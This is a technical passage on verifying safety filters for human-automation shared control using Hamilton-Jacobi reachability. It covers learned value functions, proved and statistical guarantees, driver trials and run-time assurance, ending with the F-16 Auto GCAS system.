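Tests in a simulator avoid the danger. Strong and colleagues describe how to combine the two sources, taking the bound from the data close to the samples and from a model with a known maximum error elsewhere. For an opposing operator, the program would make this choice for each pair of inputs before taking the minimum over d. A simulator could then cover the inputs that are too dangerous to try in a real vehicle. But its maximum error would have to hold for a stalling wing or a sliding tyre with an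 operator pushing the wrong way, and engineers have the fewest measurements to check it against in those conditions.

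## Safe sets computed by neural networks and the strength of their guarantees

Grid methods are practical only up to about six state variables, and a vehicle that a human can override may need more. A slow trim surface adds one, and the automation's estimates about the operator add others. A neural network can represent the value function V without a grid, using several hundred thousand weights to compute V at any state. But training leaves errors at states that nobody can identify beforehand, so the computed safe set can be trusted only as far as the evidence about those errors allows.

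### Fitting a network to the Hamilton-Jacobi equation

In 2021 Somil Bansal and Claire Tomlin introduced DeepReach, which trains a network to satisfy the reachability equation itself. The program draws random states and horizons, computes the derivatives of the network's output, and adjusts the weights to shrink the residual

|min{ −∂V/∂t + H(x, ∇V), l(x) − V(x, t) }|

The true value function has a residual of zero, so training doesn't need examples of correct values. It starts with short horizons and gradually lengthens them. Lin and Bansal (2022) explain in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* that the computation required grows with the complexity of the value function rather than with the number of grid points. Newer versions define V(x, t) = l(x) + t · O(x, t), where O is the network's output, so V equals the margin l at horizon zero regardless of the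 network's weights.

When the automation's and the operator's inputs have separate, linear effects, a formula gives the best and worst inputs in the Hamiltonian. When one input changes the effect of the other, as with steering and a gear lever, there may be no formula, and the program must solve a small optimisation problem at every sampled state. *Implicit DeepReach Without Implicit Differentiation* (2026) keeps that optimisation in training and derives the gradients without differentiating through it.

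A small residual at the sampled points does not ensure an accurate solution. In *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis*, Feng, Qiu and Bansal (2025) trained DeepReach on a drone that moves only up and down between the ground and a ceiling. The solution it learned was physically impossible, and no part of its safe set passed verification. They then added training labels for V, computed with a method based on model predictive control, which repeatedly simulates possible inputs a short way ahead and picks the best. For each of a few hundred states, the program simulates 100 random variations of an input sequence, keeps the best one and repeats this ten times. The label is the smallest margin along the best trajectory. Apart from time-step errors, it cannot exceed the true value. Training on both the labels and the residual gave a verified safe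 set covering 24.6 per cent of the state space, compared with 26.2 per cent for the true safe set.

The method does not model an opponent, and Feng, Qiu and Bansal name disturbances as an open problem. If an operator opposed the controller, computing each label would also require finding the operator's worst-case response, and a search that missed it could make the label too high.

### Learning from the safety Bellman equation

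Reinforcement learning works in time steps instead. If x′ is the state one step after x under the input u, the value function for an unlimited horizon satisfies the *safety Bellman equation*:

V(x) = min{ l(x), max over u of V(x′) }

This equation is the dynamic-programming rule behind the Hamilton-Jacobi equation, applied one step at a time. For an opposing operator, a minimum over d follows the maximum over u, as in the Hamiltonian. A program can learn from this one-step equation using only simulated steps, without a formula for the dynamics. Some filters learn a value for each pair of state and input, so they don't have to predict x′ while running.

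The equation has too many solutions. In the double integrator, the constant function V = −100 satisfies it wherever the margin is above −100, and a learning program that starts there stays there. A discount factor γ, slightly below 1, removes the false solutions:

V(x) = (1 − γ) l(x) + γ min{ l(x), max over u of V(x′) }

Each update now shrinks the difference between any two candidate functions to at most γ times its previous size, so only one function can satisfy the equation.

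Discounting also gives extra weight to the present margin, so the discounted value is never below the true one and may be well above it. For example, the double integrator at position 3 with speed 3.5, a neutral operator and full braking of 3 overruns the limit by 0.04, so V is −0.04. With time steps of 0.1 and γ = 0.95, the discounted value is 0.36, which wrongly marks the state as safe. With γ = 0.999, it is −0.03, which has the correct sign. A program can raise γ towards 1 during training, but errors in the computed value then shrink more slowly.

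An opponent makes training less stable because the automation's policy, the opponent's policy and the value function all change together, so each learns from targets that keep changing. Feng, Sahin and colleagues avoid this by setting each input to its upper and lower limit in turn and comparing the network's values for the resulting states. Each policy then learns to copy the better choice for its own side. Training works backwards from the end of the horizon in short windows, freezing each window before starting the next. The method assumes that both inputs enter the dynamics linearly and separately, which excludes the gear lever.

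### Small errors at the boundary

An error of 0.05 in V is harmless where V is 3, but where V is near zero it can change the sign of V and so misclassify the state. If a network overestimates V by 0.05 at every state of the double integrator, again with a neutral operator, about 0.5 per cent of the states it classifies as safe are unsafe. These states all lie along the boundary, where a safety controller has to act, and from them the vehicle crosses the limit at speeds of up to 0.55 despite full braking.

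Errors from fitting the equation may also lean towards the unsafe side. In *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, Jang and Xiao consider functions that start from the correct margin and satisfy the equation everywhere except at creases. They prove that, without an opponent, such a function can lie above the true value but never below it. Their own training method therefore replaces the equation with two inequalities:

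W ≤ l and H(x, ∇W) − ∂W/∂t ≥ 0 wherever W ≥ 0

Any function W that meets both conditions accepts only safe states. The network's structure enforces the first condition almost exactly. Training enlarges the accepted set while penalising violations of the second condition. The program also searches for the worst violations and retrains the network on them.

In simulations of a ten-dimensional quadrotor, between 0.004 and 0.16 per cent of flights from states the cautious network accepted as safe ended in a collision, depending on the obstacles. For DeepReach networks trained separately on each scene, the range was 0.10 to 13.2 per cent. But among dense obstacles, the cautious network accepted only 79 per cent of a reference safe set, while DeepReach accepted more than 99 per cent. Jang and Xiao do not claim a formal guarantee, because training encourages the second inequality but does not ensure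 that it holds.

### Three grades of guarantee

A *proved* guarantee holds for every state in a stated region. A *statistical* guarantee bounds the share of bad states under a stated sampling distribution, at a stated confidence level. An *empirical* result describes what happened in trials.

The racing experiments by Feng, Sahin and colleagues belong to the empirical grade. The researchers trained a network to estimate safety from an overhead image of the track and the car's motion, under disturbances such as sideways drift and weakened controls. In 50 simulated runs on unfamiliar tracks, a filter based on the network prevented every collision, whereas the unfiltered controller crashed in 48 per cent of runs. At 95 per cent confidence, 50 runs without a collision are still compatible with a collision rate of almost 6 per cent. A small physical car then completed ten laps without a collision.

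### Proving a bound on the error

A proof requires a program that can check all states in a region at once. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver searches for numbers that satisfy a formula and can prove that none exist. The engineer writes the network, its derivatives and the dynamics as one formula, then uses the solver to search for a state whose residual is above a chosen limit. If the solver finds one, the engineer trains the network on more samples near that state. If the solver proves there is none, the residual is within the limit throughout the region.

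Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, turn such a limit into a safe set. If the network's error at horizon zero is at most ε₁ and its residual is at most ε₂, then its error at horizon t is at most

ε = ε₁ + ε₂t

Every state with a learned value of at least ε therefore has a true value of at least zero. The theorem covers an opposing player because the Hamiltonian contains the minimum over d.

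The published case is much smaller than that theorem allows. It uses a double integrator with one input, a horizon of one time unit and a network with 16 neurons in its hidden layer. The solver certified an error bound of 0.30 in 23 minutes. After the network was retrained on a counterexample, the solver certified 0.27 and then 0.243, which took 92 minutes. Further training could not reach the next target of 0.219. In the running example with a neutral operator, an error bound of 0.243 would reduce the certified share of the constraint set from 86 to 79 per cent.

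CARe's bound grows with the horizon, and it does not apply directly to the discounted values that reinforcement learning produces. Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Learned via Reinforcement Learning*, use the discount to bound the error instead. Suppose one update changes the learned function by at most ς. An update also shrinks the distance e to the true solution to at most γe. So e ≤ ς + γe, which gives

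e ≤ ς / (1 − γ)

The error can be 20 times the change in one update at γ = 0.95, and 1,000 times at γ = 0.999. A similar bound applies in continuous time, where the error is at most the residual divided by the discount rate.

Their value function also avoids the sign change that discounting caused above. It adds up a cost that is negative inside a target set and zero elsewhere, so the total is negative exactly when the system can reach the target. The only demonstration is again a double integrator, with one input and no opponent. The network has two layers of 40 neurons, and the solver proved that its error is at most 0.1 for positions and velocities between −2.5 and 2.5. A separate numerical solution differed from the network by about 0.01.

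If the target represents failure, this construction can prove that some inputs lead to failure from a state, but it follows from the theorem that it cannot prove any state safe. The true value is never above zero, and it equals zero wherever the system cannot reach the target. With an error bound of 0.1, the method cannot distinguish such a state from one whose value is slightly negative. CARe does not have this problem because its value is a margin that can be well above zero.

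Neither result is close to being usable on a vehicle. DeepReach networks commonly have three layers of 512 neurons, and Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues acknowledge that their solver, dReal, limits the size of the network. Both methods also check the residual only inside a chosen region. If trajectories can leave that region, a small residual inside it does not determine the value near its edge. A human override is a likely cause of leaving.

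The proofs also cover the value function, not the controller. Muenprasitivej and Aksaray (2026), in *Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability*, point out that the policy derived from the network remains uncertified. The control input depends on the network's gradient, which may be wrong. A proof of Jang and Xiao's two inequalities would cover the controller as well, and they plan to attempt one.

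### Bounding the share of bad states

Simulation tests the controller that will actually run, and it works for networks of any size. Lin and Bansal use it to correct a learned value function:

1. Draw N random states whose learned value is above a threshold.
2. Simulate the vehicle from each state with the controller derived from the network.
3. If any simulation fails, raise the threshold to the highest learned value among the failures and draw a fresh sample.
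4. If none fails, accept all states above the threshold.

This is an application of *scenario optimisation*, which replaces a condition on every possible case with the same condition on a random sample. The reasoning behind the bound is short. If more than a share ε of the accepted states were bad, N independent draws would miss all of them with a probability below (1 − ε)^N. Setting this equal to a small number β gives the bound on ε at confidence 1 − β. For 10,000 samples without a failure and β = 10⁻⁶,

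ε = 1 − (10⁻⁶)^(1/10,000) ≈ 0.0014

So, with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁶, at most about 0.14 per cent of the accepted states are bad. Lin and Bansal's simpler formula, N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + 1), gives a looser bound of 0.30 per cent for the same sample. One failure among the 10,000 samples would raise the exact bound from 0.14 to 0.17 per cent.

Raising the confidence by reducing β to 10⁻¹² only doubles the bound on the share of bad states, but lowering that bound to one in a million takes 13.8 million simulations without a failure.

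*Conformal prediction* gives a similar bound by ranking simulated states. Each state's score is its learned value if the simulation fails and minus infinity if it succeeds. A new state from the same distribution is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. With 10,000 simulated states, the chance that the new one fails and scores above every earlier failure is at most 1 in 10,001, averaged over possible samples. At confidence 1 − 10⁻⁶, the bound is again 0.14 per cent. The method still works when some simulations fail, because the highest score among the failures becomes the threshold. But the percentage refers to all sampled states, so if only a fifth of them lie above the threshold, up to 0.7 per cent of the accepted states may fail.

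Testing many thresholds on the same sample makes it more likely that one will pass by chance. Muenprasitivej and Aksaray compensate by dividing β by the number of thresholds. With 20 thresholds, this raises the 10,000-sample bound only from 0.14 to 0.17 per cent, and the engineer can then keep the largest set that passes.

Recent results show how far the grades are apart in scale:

| Test | State variables | Kind of evidence | Result |
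|---|---|---|---|
| Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues, double integrator | 2 | Proved | Value error at most 0.243 |
| Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues, double integrator | 2 | Proved | Value error at most 0.1 |
| Feng, Qiu and Bansal, race car | 7 | Statistical, at most 0.1% bad | 76% of the state space accepted |
| Feng, Qiu and Bansal, quadrotor near a pillar | 13 | Statistical, at most 0.1% bad | 94% of the state space accepted |
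| Feng, Qiu and Bansal, linked network | 40 | Statistical, at most 0.1% bad | 97% of the true set recovered |
| Feng, Sahin and colleagues, quadrotor at a gate | 13 | Statistical, at most 1% bad | 3.7% of the state space accepted |
| Feng, Sahin and colleagues, linked network | 80 | Comparison with a known solution | 2.1% of bad states wrongly accepted |

The accepted share at the gate is small mainly because gravity makes most random starting states ones from which no controller could succeed. The 40- and 80-dimensional results are less impressive than their dimensions suggest. In these networks, one variable influences all the others, which do not influence each other, so the problem splits into many two-variable problems, and this provides the true solution for comparison. A vehicle whose variables all interact would be a harder test.

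A statistical pass also does not rule out failures. In another test by Feng, Sahin and colleagues, two cars had to pass each other at a bottleneck, and all the starting states of interest passed verification at the 1 per cent level. Of 100,000 simulated runs from those states, 286 failed. These failures are consistent with the guarantee.

### An operator who steers towards the errors

These percentages apply to the distribution used in the test, not to the distribution of states that the running system visits. Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026) state this limit for their own bounds in *From Global to Local*. An operator who shares the controls helps determine which states the system visits, and an opposing operator can make their distribution as unfavourable as the dynamics allow.

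Suppose an operator drives the double integrator freely until the learned value reaches zero, and the automation then takes over and brakes at 3. The network is exact except for vehicles moving right at speeds between 4.0 and 4.1, where it overestimates V by 0.1. The wrongly accepted states make up about 0.01 per cent of the accepted set, and 10,000 random samples miss all of them about one time in three. But an operator who approaches the right-hand limit at speed 4.05 enters these states on every attempt, so the automation brakes too late and the vehicle crosses the limit at a speed of 0.77.

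The operator can find the pocket by trying different speeds against the filter, without knowing anything about the network, and someone who merely likes to drive fast may find it by accident. A statistical bound carries over to a new distribution only if the change is limited. If no group of states is more than 100 times as likely in use as in the test, a bound of 0.14 per cent becomes 14 per cent. No such limit exists for an opponent who can return to the same state at will.

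One response is to verify safety locally. In Smith and colleagues' simulated drone race, which has twelve state variables, a program first certifies a cautious safe set for the whole region. When the drone is outside that set, the program draws 158 random states from a ball around the nearest point on the set's boundary and simulates them. If any fail, it shrinks the ball to exclude them and samples again. If none fail, at most 10 per cent of the states in the ball are unsafe, with 99.9 per cent confidence.

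Local sampling would work well for the pocket of wrongly accepted states in the double integrator. In a square half a unit wide that contains the pocket, these states fill 4 per cent of the area, and 158 samples miss them with a probability of only 0.2 per cent. This advantage disappears with more dimensions, because with twelve state variables, a pocket a fifth as wide as the box in each direction fills four billionths of its volume. Smith and colleagues' complete calculation also took 126 milliseconds on average, longer than the 100-millisecond control step. The rival drone followed a fixed controller that did not look for weaknesses.

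Another option is to sample operator policies as well as starting states. Each trial draws a rule for the operator, such as a steady push, a sudden reversal or a recorded override. In the double integrator, a rule that picks a random speed up to 5 and drives at the right-hand limit finds the pocket in 2 per cent of trials. The probability that 500 such trials all miss it is about 0.004 per cent, so they are far more informative than 10,000 random states. The bound covers operators whose behaviour resembles the mixture of rules. Adding an adversary trained against the controller being tested makes the test harder, but finding no failures may only mean that the adversary learned badly.

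Muenprasitivej and Aksaray sample only the starting states and calculate a bound on the effect of every permitted disturbance. They simulate a robot without disturbances and enlarge the obstacles by the greatest distance that a disturbance could have moved it. For their small disturbances, this distance is about 0.55 units after eight seconds. If the operator's input is treated as a disturbance, it doesn't have to match any distribution, but the bound does not account for the automation's course corrections. An operator who can add an acceleration of 2 to the double integrator can move it by up to t² units in time t. After two time units, this is 4 units, nearly the whole distance from mid-track to the limit.

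A safety margin in the filter is simpler. If the automation took over at a learned value of 0.1 instead of zero, the pocket would be harmless, and the certified share would fall only from 86 to 83 per cent. But the engineer has to know that no error exceeds 0.1. Random samples bound how common the errors are, but not how large the rarest ones might be. An SMT proof bounds their size for every state that an operator could choose, but so far only for networks with at most 80 neurons and two state variables.

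## Filters that correct the operator: method and trials with drivers

Driver-assistance systems often reverse the roles considered so far. The human drives all the time, and the automation changes the human's input only when it would endanger the vehicle. This is the filtered override, which kept 86 per cent of the double integrator's constraint set safe whatever the operator did. The operator gives up some control in return, so how the filter intervenes matters as well as whether the vehicle stays safe.

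*On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) describes any such filter as a set of acceptable inputs at each state and a rule for moving the proposed input into that set.

### Taking over at the boundary or changing as little as possible

The simplest design, a boundary filter, leaves the driver's input unchanged while V(x) > 0. When V reaches zero, the filter switches to a fallback policy that applies the safest input available. That input is usually at the limit of the controls, and Borquez and colleagues point out that switching to it makes the motion jerky. Oh and colleagues, who study shared control of a racing car, add that the switch can surprise and confuse the driver.

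Their alternative changes the driver's input as little as possible. It uses a function Q(x, u), which gives the smallest margin the vehicle will reach if it applies u for one time step and the best possible inputs afterwards:

Q(x, u) = min{ l(x), V(x′) }

As in the safety Bellman equation, x′ is the next state. The value function is the highest Q available at each state, so V(x) = max over u of Q(x, u). When the driver proposes an input d, the filter applies the input u closest to d that satisfies

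Q(x, u) ≥ γV(x)

The number γ is at least 0 and below 1, and is unrelated to the discount factor used in training. It sets the minimum share of the current safety value V that must remain after one step. With γ = 0.7, V may fall by at most 30 per cent per step.

Inside the safe set, at least one input always satisfies this condition. The fallback input has Q = V, and V ≥ γV whenever V is not negative. Any input that satisfies the condition leads to a state with V(x′) ≥ Q(x, u) ≥ γV(x) ≥ 0, which is again in the safe set. The same argument applies at x′, so the vehicle never leaves the set. Outside the set V is negative and γV is greater than V, so no input qualifies. (One lemma in the paper's appendix wrongly covers all states, but the theorem needs it only inside the safe set.)

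Suppose the double integrator's filter can brake at up to 3 and acts every 0.1 time units, and the driver coasts towards the right-hand limit at speed 3. V is then the gap to the limit that would remain after an emergency stop. The boundary filter does nothing until position 3.5, where V is zero, and then brakes fully. The other filter acts earlier. Coasting for one step lowers V by 0.3, and with γ = 0.7 the condition allows this only while V is at least 1. The filter therefore begins to act at position 2.5 and increases the braking from zero to about 2.3 over the next half time unit. With γ = 0 it would not act until position 3.2 and would then need full braking almost at once.

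The boundary filter has another weakness when it acts in steps, because it tests the current state, not the driver's input. If the driver accelerates at 3 from a state with V = 0.5 and speed 3, V falls to −0.13 before the next test, and failure is then unavoidable. A practical version has to switch at a threshold above zero.

A conventional smallest-change filter calculates V(x′) for each candidate input, so it needs the dynamics f to predict x′. Q takes the input as an argument, so a trained network gives Q(x, u) directly and the filter needs no equations of motion while it runs. Training doesn't need them either, because simulated steps are enough.

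### A trial with 83 drivers

Oh and colleagues tested both filters in Assetto Corsa, a realistic racing simulator that they treated as a black box. At each step the networks received 133 numbers, including the car's speed, the slip of its tyres and its distances to the edges of the track over the last four time steps, the curvature of the track ahead, and the position and speed of the nearest opponent. The safety margin was the distance to the edge of the track or to that opponent, whichever was smaller. Training took 12.8 million steps and more than three weeks, mainly because the simulator runs only in real time.

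Each training episode began with the simulated car at a standstill on the track, where it was trivially safe. A racing policy therefore first drove the car up to speed, and then random or deliberately harmful inputs pushed it towards danger. In some episodes the throttle stayed fully open, because human drivers often miss the braking point before a corner.

The researchers chose γ = 0.7 after trying the filter themselves. They also tested ten values of γ with a racing policy in place of a human driver. Higher values made the driving smoother but changed the policy's inputs more, and 0.7 scored best on a measure that combined the two.

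The 83 participants drove on a simulated Silverstone circuit with a steering wheel and pedals, against a single car whose lower power encouraged overtaking. The smooth filter assisted 29 of them and the boundary filter another 29, while 25 had no filter. The three groups had similar average driving experience. Everyone drove for five minutes without help, ten minutes under the assigned condition and five more minutes without help. Before the middle session, all participants were told only that they might receive assistance, so that any placebo effect would be the same in each group. Arrows on the screen showed the direction and size of each correction.

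The smooth filter brought failures close to zero. Drivers who used it left the track less often than drivers without a filter and had fewer failures overall, and both differences were statistically significant. They also had fewer collisions, but not significantly fewer. Both kinds of failure were less frequent with the smooth filter than with the boundary filter, but neither difference was significant. The trial therefore supports using a filter but does not establish that the smooth filter is safer than the boundary filter.

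The smooth filter changed the driver's input more often than the boundary filter (30.3 per cent of the time, against 19.7 per cent), but by less on average (0.184, against 0.305). The size of a change is the distance between the driver's input and the applied one, with steering, throttle and brake each on a scale from −1 to 1. If the averages include the time without intervention, as the paper's plots of this measure do, the average change during interventions was about 0.6 for the smooth filter and 1.5 for the boundary filter.

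Drivers with the smooth filter reported a significantly stronger sense of control than drivers with the boundary filter, whose scores fell after the unassisted first session. The smooth-filter group also found the driving smoother than the boundary group did, and was more satisfied than either of the other groups. Participants rated the boundary filter as less predictable than no assistance, but answers to the two questions behind that rating hardly agreed, so the rating is weak evidence.

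Drivers without a filter had the highest average score for sense of control, but it was not significantly higher than the score for drivers with the smooth filter. Oh and colleagues conclude that their filter does not compromise agency. However, with fewer than 30 people in each group, the trial could have missed a moderate loss of agency. The smooth filter also differs from the other filter in two ways, since it starts earlier and stays closer to the driver's input. Drivers may have preferred it for either reason.

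The last session tested whether drivers had come to rely on the filters. Average lap times kept falling in the group without a filter. In both filter groups, they rose after the help ended and were slightly higher than in the unassisted group. None of these differences was significant, and drivers who lose useful help may slow down even if they have not become dependent on it. Oh and colleagues treat over-reliance as a possible risk of longer use, but ten minutes of assistance was too short to measure that risk.

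### From the theorem to the trained filter

The safety theorem assumes that Q and V are exact. For their trained networks, Oh and colleagues claim only a very high rate of safety in practice. Their filter is meant to search all possible inputs for the acceptable one closest to the driver's. When it did so with the learned Q, the safety results were unsatisfactory, probably because such a search tends to select inputs whose Q the network overestimates.

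The final version considers only 2,000 inputs on the straight line between the driver's input and the fallback input. Every correction is therefore a blend of the two, with a weight that depends on the Q condition and can change 30 times a second. This restriction compensated for the network's errors well enough to bring failures close to zero, but the correction is no longer the smallest possible. If a driver steers well but brakes too late, moving towards the fallback input will usually change the steering too.

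During training, the other car was part of the simulator and drove in the simulator's own style, rather than acting as an opponent in the Hamiltonian. Oh and colleagues explain that a filter that guarded against every possible swerve would make side-by-side racing impossible, and that they therefore cannot guarantee there will be no collisions. The training and the trial also used the same circuit, in ideal weather.

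The evidence is also limited because the smooth filter's group drove with it for only 290 minutes in total. Even if nobody had failed in that time, a rate of one failure every 97 minutes would be possible at 95 per cent confidence. The participants were also trying to race and had not been asked to look for weaknesses in the filter. A driver who looked for them might find states where the learned value is too high.

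The reported design also does not test a driver who can cancel the filter. Cancelling turns a filtered override into a complete one, and the theorem no longer applies. In the double integrator, the boundary filter acts when V is already zero, so a driver who cancels it at that moment has no time left to begin braking. The smooth filter with γ = 0.7 first acts at V = 1, so a driver coasting at speed 3 has another 0.33 time units to begin braking. If the units are seconds, this is still shorter than any average takeover time in the studies that Liang and colleagues reviewed.

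### Other trials with operators

An earlier filter plans a safe sequence of inputs at every step instead of relying on a stored value function. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues, 2021) describes this filter, which was built for a 1:28-scale car. Eighty times a second, it searches for a sequence of 60 inputs that keeps the car on the track and brings it to a state from which a simple controller can continue safely. The first input must be as close as possible to the driver's. If the driver's own input can start such a sequence, the filter passes it through. Unlike the Q-based filter, this one needs a model of the car and its tyres at run time.

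Tearle and colleagues had a person drive the car by joystick. After a normal start, the driver deliberately failed to steer round corners or swerved towards the wall, and the car stayed on the track. This is closer to a test of an opposing operator than the racing trial was, but it lasted only one lap. The mathematical guarantee is also incomplete, because the solver can violate the track limits for a penalty and the final safe set is valid only where the track's curvature is constant. The same filter then kept the car on the track while a neural network learned to race it, since the method does not depend on who or what proposes the input.

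*Minimal Intervention Shared Control with Guaranteed Safety under Non-Convex Constraints* (Chaubey, Verdoja and colleagues, 2025) applies the smallest-change principle to systems with known linear equations and bounded disturbances. Its filter picks the input closest to the user's that keeps the next state in a precomputed safe set, whatever the disturbance. The program computes a separate safe set for each side of each obstacle, and the solver chooses a side at every step. The filter therefore never averages a path round the left with one round the right, as a simple blend can.

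Chaubey and colleagues tested the filter with 66 participants in a simulated environment. The filter kept to the safety constraints, reduced the participants' workload, and improved their trust, sense of control and performance. The method guarantees safety as long as the equations are right, so the trial is more informative about how people respond to the filter than about its safety. The researchers also ran the filter on a real robot arm without collisions.

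Operators keep most of the authority in Sambhus, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), *Teleoperator-Aware and CBF-Based Adaptive Nonlinear MPC for Shared Autonomy in Obstacle Avoidance*. In 50 trials, ten people steered a four-legged robot among ten obstacles. With assistance, the robot followed a weighted average of the operator's command and a planner's. The planner's weight was 0.3, and it fell to 0.1 whenever the operator moved the joystick. A planner with so little authority cannot always counteract an operator who steers towards an obstacle, so its safety constraints were soft.

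Nobody hit an obstacle in any trial, with or without assistance. Assistance cut the operators' effort by 51 per cent and reduced their use of the joystick from 88 to 42 per cent of the time. Sambhus and colleagues found no significant safety gain, as the robot's closest approach to an obstacle averaged about 0.45 metres in both conditions. But in their simulations with a nearly perfect operator, the robot came closer than the intended minimum of 0.5 metres in all ten unassisted runs and in none of the ten assisted ones.

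In Zhang and Tron (2026), *Learning Personalized Safety Interventions for Haptic Human-Robot Shared Control*, a program computes a filtered input, but the drone follows the operator's command. The operator feels the difference between the two as a force on the control device and can push through it. The usual safety guarantee requires the drone to follow the filtered input, so here the filter is only advisory. Users can also train the program to adjust the strength of the force. In a demonstration with a real drone, the operator asked for no force near one of three obstacles, and the program applied none there. Zhang and Tron did not run a safety trial with participants, so there is no evidence of how often operators would push through the force and crash.

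Developers can test shared control more cheaply with a simulated partner, but a surgical study from October 2026 found that the results may not carry over to people. Zhang, Handwerker and Varga (2026), in *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Safety-Aware Haptic Shared Control in Surgical Robotics*, trained robot policies to move a simulated instrument past an obstacle, with the robot's force added to the human's. Two of their learning algorithms, MADDPG and rMAPPO, penalise unsafe states, while a third, the epigraph method, treats safety as a constraint. Each algorithm trained one set of policies with a fixed formula in the human role and another with a partner that learned alongside the robot. Two people then took over that role for 60 runs. With a spherical obstacle, the policies trained with the fixed partner performed as follows:

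| Algorithm | Steps to finish, simulated partner | Steps to finish, real operators | Time in collision, simulated partner | Time in collision, real operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | 1,200 (time limit) | 551 | 0% | 1.9% |
| rMAPPO | 897 | 625 | 0% | 2.1% |
| Epigraph method | 1,025 | 543 | 0% | 0% |

rMAPPO was the fastest of the three algorithms with the simulated partner but the slowest with real operators. Two algorithms that had produced no collisions in simulation produced some with people. Policies trained with a learning partner transferred less well to real operators. The rMAPPO policy trained this way completed only seven of its ten runs with people, and its force opposed the operator's in 99.7 per cent of the steps in which both were pushing.

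Zhang and colleagues present these results as descriptive because they had only two operators and one trained copy of each policy. The same two people had provided the movements used to calibrate the control device. The study is too small to show which algorithm is best for surgeons, but it gives a concrete reason to check simulated operators against real ones, including the artificial operator policies sampled in statistical tests.

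## From a mathematical certificate to approval

A regulator has to decide whether a particular vehicle may operate in conditions that neither the model behind a safe set nor the people in a trial completely represent. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) separates the activities that lead to such a decision. *Verification* checks whether a system meets its requirements, and a reachability calculation contributes only to this activity. *Validation* checks whether the system meets the needs of its users. Certification, as aviation uses the word, checks whether the system conforms to the standards for its class, so it belongs with approval rather than with mathematical certificates.

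### What a safe set leaves open

The regulator also needs evidence that the dynamics, sensors, software and input bounds in the calculation match those of the real vehicle. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a significant deviation from the model invalidates any guarantee derived from it. Zhao and colleagues compare formal methods, such as reachability analysis, with simulated scenarios and road tests. Formal methods can cover every scenario the model can express, and they make it easier to verify a system again after a change. But their models are the least realistic of the three because detailed models are too hard to compute with, so the evidence that the model matches the vehicle has to come from measurements.

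Those measurements apply only to a defined range of conditions, which engineers call the *operational design domain*. It might specify the road surface, weather and speeds. Suppose the double integrator's automation can brake at 3 on a dry track and at 2 on a wet one. A certificate computed with 3 must exclude wet tracks, and the vehicle needs a way to detect them. Otherwise the engineer has to use 2 throughout, which lowers the certified share with a neutral operator from 86 to 79 per cent.

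Testing alone cannot replace the mathematics. In commercial aviation, a failure is "extremely improbable" if its probability is one in a billion per flight hour. Showing this through test flights, at 95 per cent confidence, would take three billion hours without a failure. Zhao and colleagues add that nobody has settled whether automated cars must be retested after each software update, or how much of a manufacturer's own testing should count towards approval.

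### Run-time assurance

*Run-time assurance* checks a complicated controller's commands while the vehicle is operating, instead of verifying the controller itself. Hobbs and colleagues describe a design with four parts. The primary controller, which may be a neural network or a human, controls the vehicle in normal operation. A monitor detects when the vehicle is about to violate its safety limits. A backup controller always has a simple response available, such as braking to a stop. Decision logic selects which controller's commands reach the actuators.

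In the basic version, each control step runs as follows:

1. The monitor predicts the state that the primary controller's proposed input would produce.
2. It checks whether the backup could keep the vehicle safe from that state.
3. If so, the proposed input passes through unchanged. If not, the backup's input replaces it.

The proof is the same as for the driver-assistance filters. If the model is right, a vehicle that starts in a state where the backup can keep it safe will stay safe.

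The check can use a safe set computed in advance. If the system has too many state variables for that, the monitor can simulate the backup from the predicted state. The simulated path must stay within the constraint set and end in a *backup set*, a small region where the vehicle can remain safe indefinitely. In this region, a car might be at a standstill, and an aeroplane might be circling at a safe height. One simulation takes little computation, but a longer prediction is more sensitive to noise and model errors.

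The main argument for this design is that the proof makes no assumption about the primary controller. Engineers have to verify the monitor, the backup and the switching logic, and these don't become more complicated when the learned policy does. They can retrain the policy without repeating the verification. Hobbs and colleagues describe a variant in which even the backup needs no verification, because if it fails to produce a new safe path, the vehicle follows the last one that passed the check.

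They also caution that run-time assurance does not remove the need for some confidence in the primary controller. For example, if the backup fails once in 10,000 uses and the controller triggers it once an hour, the vehicle fails about once in 10,000 hours. For the vehicle to fail only once in a billion hours with the same backup, the controller could trigger it only once in 100,000 hours.

The monitor also depends on its model. If the brakes are weaker than the model assumes, the backup takes over too late, however good the learned policy is. Hobbs and colleagues therefore recommend models with explicit bounds on the uncertainty. The monitor is also vulnerable to sensor faults. If it uses the same faulty sensor as the policy, it may approve a control input that the fault has made dangerous.

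### Ground collision avoidance on fighter aircraft

The F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is a form of run-time assurance in which the pilot is the primary controller. Earlier systems only issued warnings. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* (Griffin, Turner and colleagues, 2012) explains that a warning had to come early enough for the pilot to react, so it often came when there was no real danger, and pilots learned to ignore it. Others missed it because they were overloaded, disoriented or unconscious.

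Auto GCAS repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled to wings-level and then pulled up at 5 g. A second routine scans a digital terrain map, usually over a fan-shaped area ahead of the aircraft. It divides the area into strips across the flight path and keeps the highest point in each to produce a two-dimensional terrain profile. If the predicted path touches the profile, the system flies the manoeuvre and returns control once the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

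The engineers also had to keep the system from interrupting pilots who had the situation under control. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground at various angles and speeds and began to recover when they no longer felt comfortable. The results led to a limit of 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which the manoeuvre could still clear the ground. An automatic recovery that begins within that time does not count as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have acted.

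In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g over Arizona. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the cockpit warning sounded and the instructor called over the radio. The automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground. A safety certificate that depended on the pilot's help would not have held in this case.

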